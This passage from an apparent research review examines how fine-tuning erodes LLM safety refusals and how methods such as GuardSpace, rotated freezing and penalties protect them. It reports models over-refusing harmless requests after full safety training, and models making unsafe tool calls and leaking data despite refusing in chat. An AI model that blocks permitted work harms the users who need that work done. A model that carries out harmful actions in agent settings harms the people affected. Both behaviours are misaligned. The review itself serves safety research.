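Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time and solved 13.8% of the math problems. With GuardSpace, the model therefore stayed nearly as safe as before and learned at least as much math as with ordinary LoRA. The small differences in accuracy may be noise, because GuardSpace's accuracy varied between 22.4% and 28.6% with no clear trend as the share of harmful data changed.

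Most of GuardSpace's benefit came from resisting harmful training examples. On clean data, ordinary LoRA did much less damage, and AsFT protected the model about as well as GuardSpace. The clean-data results matter for keeping values apart from new skills because learning a skill usually resembles that case.

Almost all of the protection came from the projection. With 10% harmful data, harmful answers rose to 52.0% when Zhang and colleagues removed the projection and kept the components frozen, but only to 5.2% when they kept the projection and unfroze the components. Freezing the components that seemed most relevant to safety gave very little protection by itself, probably because training could still move the LoRA module in directions that affected safety. This fits the earlier failure to find a set of weight directions used only for safety.

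The projection also needs enough examples of the behavior it protects. When Zhang and colleagues built it from 120 prompts, the model gave harmful answers 24.8% of the time. With more than 220 prompts, it did so between 4% and 6% of the time.

The guarantee is probably only approximate. Hundreds of prompts can easily contain more tokens than a layer has dimensions. Few directions would then be unused, and the method would have to treat rarely used ones as unused too. GuardSpace also seems to record only the prompts, not the refusals that follow them. If so, the guarantee would cover only the first token of each answer, though this may still protect refusals well because they depend heavily on how an answer starts.

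### Rotating the weights before freezing them

Freezing individual weights only partly protected safety in the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier. They argue this is because safety is spread over many weights, and propose describing the same weights in different coordinates.

For example, suppose a protected input has the pattern (1, 1), so the output is w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ doesn't protect this output, because w₂ can still change. But the two weights can be described by their sum and their difference. Freezing the sum protects the output and leaves the difference free for new learning.

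Kim and colleagues choose the new coordinates from the model's activity on harmful requests and refusals. They score each coordinate by how strongly the refusals depend on it, freeze the highest-scoring tenth, and train the rest. In the earlier experiment, this lowered the average harmfulness score to 15, compared with 34 for freezing a tenth of the ordinary weights.

The advantage was smaller in another test on Llama 2 7B Chat. After full fine-tuning on math, 20.8% of attacks succeeded and math accuracy was 41.2%. Freezing the important weights in the ordinary coordinates reduced attack success to 9.2%, with 40.4% math accuracy. Freezing them in the new coordinates reduced it to 6.9%, with 39.0% accuracy. Freezing just 1% of the weights in the new coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%, which suggests that these coordinates concentrate the behavior in fewer weights.

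### Adding safety without disturbing skills

The same idea can work in the other direction, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests without damaging its existing skills. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA does this much better than training all the weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on harmful requests with safe replies.

| Model | Successful attacks | General knowledge | Math |
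|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| All weights | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |

Lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the drop to 9.3%, because guessing on the four-option multiple-choice test would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues found that fully trained models often refused harmless requests, which would account for a score below chance.

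To see why LoRA did less damage, they compared the eight main input directions of each original weight matrix with the eight main input directions of the change that safety training made to it. They measured similarity as the largest dot product between any direction in the first group and any in the second. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a nearly separate subspace.

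Random directions would also have a low similarity score, about 0.06 in layers with 4,096 inputs if one took the largest value over all the layers. LoRA modules normally start with random input directions, so some of the separation may remain from the start. The random start can't explain all of it, because LoRA modules trained on finance and code had higher similarity than the safety module. The model's activity is better evidence, since LoRA changed it less than full training did on harmless requests and more on attacks.

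Mou and colleagues also added safety training in three rounds, each with new types of attack. The share of attacks that succeeded against the Llama model fell to 1.5%, and its other scores barely changed. But every round taught safety, so the experiment doesn't show that safety would survive if the model learned other skills afterward.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, are less optimistic about ordinary LoRA. They argue that it has trouble finding the directions relevant to safety because those directions are mixed up with unrelated concepts. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between safe and unsafe answers, then initializes the LoRA module in the corresponding directions. One model reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points higher than with full fine-tuning. They also prove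 that sparse features can identify the safety subspace more accurately than the original activity. However, the proof compares many sparse features with a single direction, the average difference between safe and unsafe activity, which can't span a subspace of several dimensions. Projection methods such as GuardSpace aren't limited to one direction.

### When the protected code is concentrated

Guard models are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions. Before the fine-tuning, one of them, Granite Guardian, refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts. Afterward it refused none, but its answers didn't comply with the prompts either.

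Their remedy resembles the penalty Faber and colleagues used on image networks. The remedy finds the directions that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and penalizes movement along them during training. The penalty becomes stronger when the gradients for safety and the new task conflict. With it, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts.

Hossain and colleagues think that guard models are fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions. If so, a compact, well-separated code could make a value easier to destroy, because a small change in the wrong place would remove all of it. Separation therefore protects a value only if training can't change the part of the model that encodes it.

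But the collapse is weak evidence for this. Granite Guardian's activity for harmful and harmless prompts became identical, which could mean the training run failed for some other reason. The scoring method, which looked for refusal phrases, is also poorly suited to guard models. By this method, another guard model refused only one of the 20 prompts before any fine-tuning.

A larger test on the third model, WildGuard, is more convincing. Successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. But successful attacks in the physical harm category rose from zero to 10%, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to too few such prompts in the data that defined the protected directions.

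### Choosing where training writes

Gradient routing lets a developer choose which weights each piece of training data can change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes applying a mask to the gradients, and this mask can differ for each piece of data. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through a connection in the network, and a value of 0 blocks it. For example, examples about honesty could change one region of the network and coding examples another.

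The mask affects only learning. Activity still flows through the whole network, so both regions can contribute to every answer. This lets values influence new skills, but training on new skills can still change how the model answers questions about values. Suppose a question about honesty activates one unit in each region, and the output is the sum of their contributions. Training on code can't change the honesty region's weight, but it can change the answer by changing the coding region's weight. To prevent this, the developer would also have to keep the coding region inactive on questions about honesty, or train the two regions to work together.

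### Why protection can wear off

A direction that is safe for one small step can become harmful after many. Suppose a refusal depends on the product of two weights, u · v, which both start at 1. Raising u and lowering v by the same small amount barely changes the product, so a projection would not remove this update. After one step of 0.1, the product is 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. After ten steps in the same direction, it is 2 × 0, or 0, and the refusal is gone.

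Recalculating the safe direction after every step helps a lot. Once u has grown and v has shrunk, the safe direction changes u by more than v. Steps of similar size each multiply the product by 0.99, so about 90% of it remains after ten steps.

Springer and colleagues show that the curvature of the new task's loss can turn later training steps towards the sensitive directions. They conclude that a projection protects only during the first steps unless the developer keeps updating it as those directions change. People might not expect this problem because, if a weight change pointed in a random direction, the share of it in the sensitive directions would be only about *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of sensitive directions and *n* is the number of weights. With 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one millionth.

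This criticism applies to some projections more than others. If GuardSpace's projection were exact, its protection of the recorded prompts would not wear off, because the changes would cancel out however large they became. In Zhang and colleagues' longest test, the attack success rate stayed near the minimum for eight passes through the training data with the projection. Without it, the rate rose above 20% after six or seven passes. The risk is greater for inputs that resemble the recorded prompts without matching them. Part of every change affects these inputs, as with the halfway pattern in the first example, and the effect grows as the model learns more.

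LoRA without a projection loses much of its protective effect as fine-tuning continues. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless instructions. After 100 examples, the model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of harmful requests with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the figures were 44.8% and 71.2%. Even then, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals, so occasional practice on such examples may be an easier defense than making the original protection permanent.

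### A value that survives but does not govern

Even if a method completely prevents new training from changing the protected behavior, the model might still fail to apply the value when it uses its new skill.

Consider a model that refuses harmful requests in chat and then learns to use tools, such as a program that sends money. Three features describe each request: whether it is harmful, whether it is ordinary chat, and whether it calls for a tool. The model adds up the weights of the features that apply, refuses if the total is above zero, and otherwise complies. Its weights start at 2 for harm, −1 for chat and 0 for tools.

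The developer records harmful and harmless chat requests and projects out the directions they span. This fixes the first two weights, but the third, the weight for tools, can still change. The model then trains on harmless tool requests, and because none of them should be refused, the weight for tools falls to −3.

| Request | Total before tool training | Total after tool training |
|---|---|---|
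| Harmful chat | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless chat | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful tool request | 2 | −1 |
| Harmless tool request | 0 | −3 |

The model's chat answers are all unchanged, so a test of chat refusals would find no damage. However, the model now carries out harmful tool requests. Detecting harm still adds 2 to the total, but for these requests that is no longer enough to produce a refusal.

More separation would make this worse. If the model represented tool requests in separate units that carried no information about harm, it could not tell harmful tool requests from harmless ones. Learning the new skill would not damage the value, but the value would have no influence on how the model used the skill.

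### Do chat refusals extend to tools?

Several recent experiments found a gap like this in real models. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared in three versions: as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools and added pressure to comply. The researchers used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as requests for protected health data or calls that skipped a required approval.

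In the second version, models made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests they refused in chat. The last two columns of the table show this percentage with neutral instructions and with an explicit safety reminder.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, neutral instructions | Unsafe calls, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
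| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe, so its low figures aren't evidence that its refusals extend well to tools.

Gupta and colleagues also found a direction associated with refusal in each model's activity. In four of the five models, activity in this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The refusal signal therefore seems to affect whether the model acts, but not to help the model choose a safer action.

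In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a model refused 58% of harmful requests in a chat format but only 3% of the same requests in an agent format, which includes descriptions of tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals fall once tools are available and fall further when the model has to act, but that the change in the model's internal activity begins as soon as the tools appear. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process images also refuse less when they use tools, perhaps partly because the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Showing the request to the model again before the final answer helped somewhat.

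These experiments don't show that protecting chat refusals causes the gap, because they tested finished models whose developers may never have trained them to refuse harmful tool requests. Models also behaved worse in experiments that trained them to use tools. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), practice at harmless web tasks made models more capable but also more likely to complete harmful tasks. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), harmless tool training raised the rate at which a model leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. These changes could come from forgetting, a failure to extend old values to new situations, or both.

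Zhang and colleagues tested only text, after training on math, movie reviews and news topics. Their results show that a model can keep its refusals through new training, but not that those refusals extend to a new kind of action. A direct test would be to protect a model's chat refusals with a method such as GuardSpace, train it to use tools, and then give it harmful requests both in chat and for tool use.

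### Sharing enough for a value to reach new skills

The failure in the worked case is avoidable, because the weight for tools fell further than it needed to. Any value between −2 and 0 would make the model refuse harmful tool requests and carry out harmless ones. Including a few harmful tool requests in the training data, with refusals as the correct answers, would keep the weight in that range. The projection allows this because it leaves the weight for tools free to change. The protected weight for harm already distinguishes the two kinds of request, so training on the new skill only has to teach the model to use that distinction.

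Protecting harmful tool requests with the same projection would prevent the model from learning to use tools more readily, because it would fix both the model's original total of 2 on those requests and the weight for tools. A larger network would have more room, but keeping an answer exactly the same is stricter than a value requires, since a refusal only needs to remain a refusal. A penalty that applies only when the total gets close to zero would protect the value and still let the model learn.

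Some evidence suggests that refusals can reach tool use in this way. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked seven models to use a particular web page for a harmful task. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of these requests, compared with 95% to 100% when they only had to summarize it. Harmful intent therefore already made them less likely to use the tool. When a model did fetch the page for a harmful task, it also wrote a refusal about a third of the time, so the decisions to act and to refuse were only partly connected.

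Nawal and colleagues then trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no examples of tool use. In three combinations of model and training method, this made the models fetch fewer pages for harmful tasks but keep using the tool for harmless ones. The models still made some harmful fetches, and each result comes from a single training run. But the training would have had no such effect if chat refusals and tool use were completely separate. The safety reminders in Gupta and colleagues' experiment also suggest that the two are connected, because a reminder can reduce unsafe calls only if the model can connect what it knows about harm with the action it is about to take.
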